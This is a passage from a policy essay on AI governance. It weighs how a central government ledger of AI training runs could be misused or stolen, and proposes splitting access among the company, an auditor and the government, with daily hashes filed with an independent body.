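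A complete central ledger would also give power to whoever held it. An official could see which company was about to train its largest model, when the run would start, and which employees could approve or stop it. If the official's government controlled export licences or access to chips, it could use the ledger to favour one developer, pressure a named research director, or delay a run for political reasons. A foreign intelligence service would have a strong incentive to steal the ledger. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could concentrate control over AI development, and a ledger meant to reveal that concentration could add to it.

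Dividing access to the records would reduce this risk. The company could keep the full entries, let an auditor inspect a sample the auditor chooses, and send the government only the totals for each category. It could also file a hash of the records with an independent body each day, so that any later changes would be detectable. After a serious incident, the government could demand the entry for a particular workload, ideally with a court's permission. This would be slower than a central database and would depend heavily on the auditor, but nobody outside the company could continuously see every run and who approved it.
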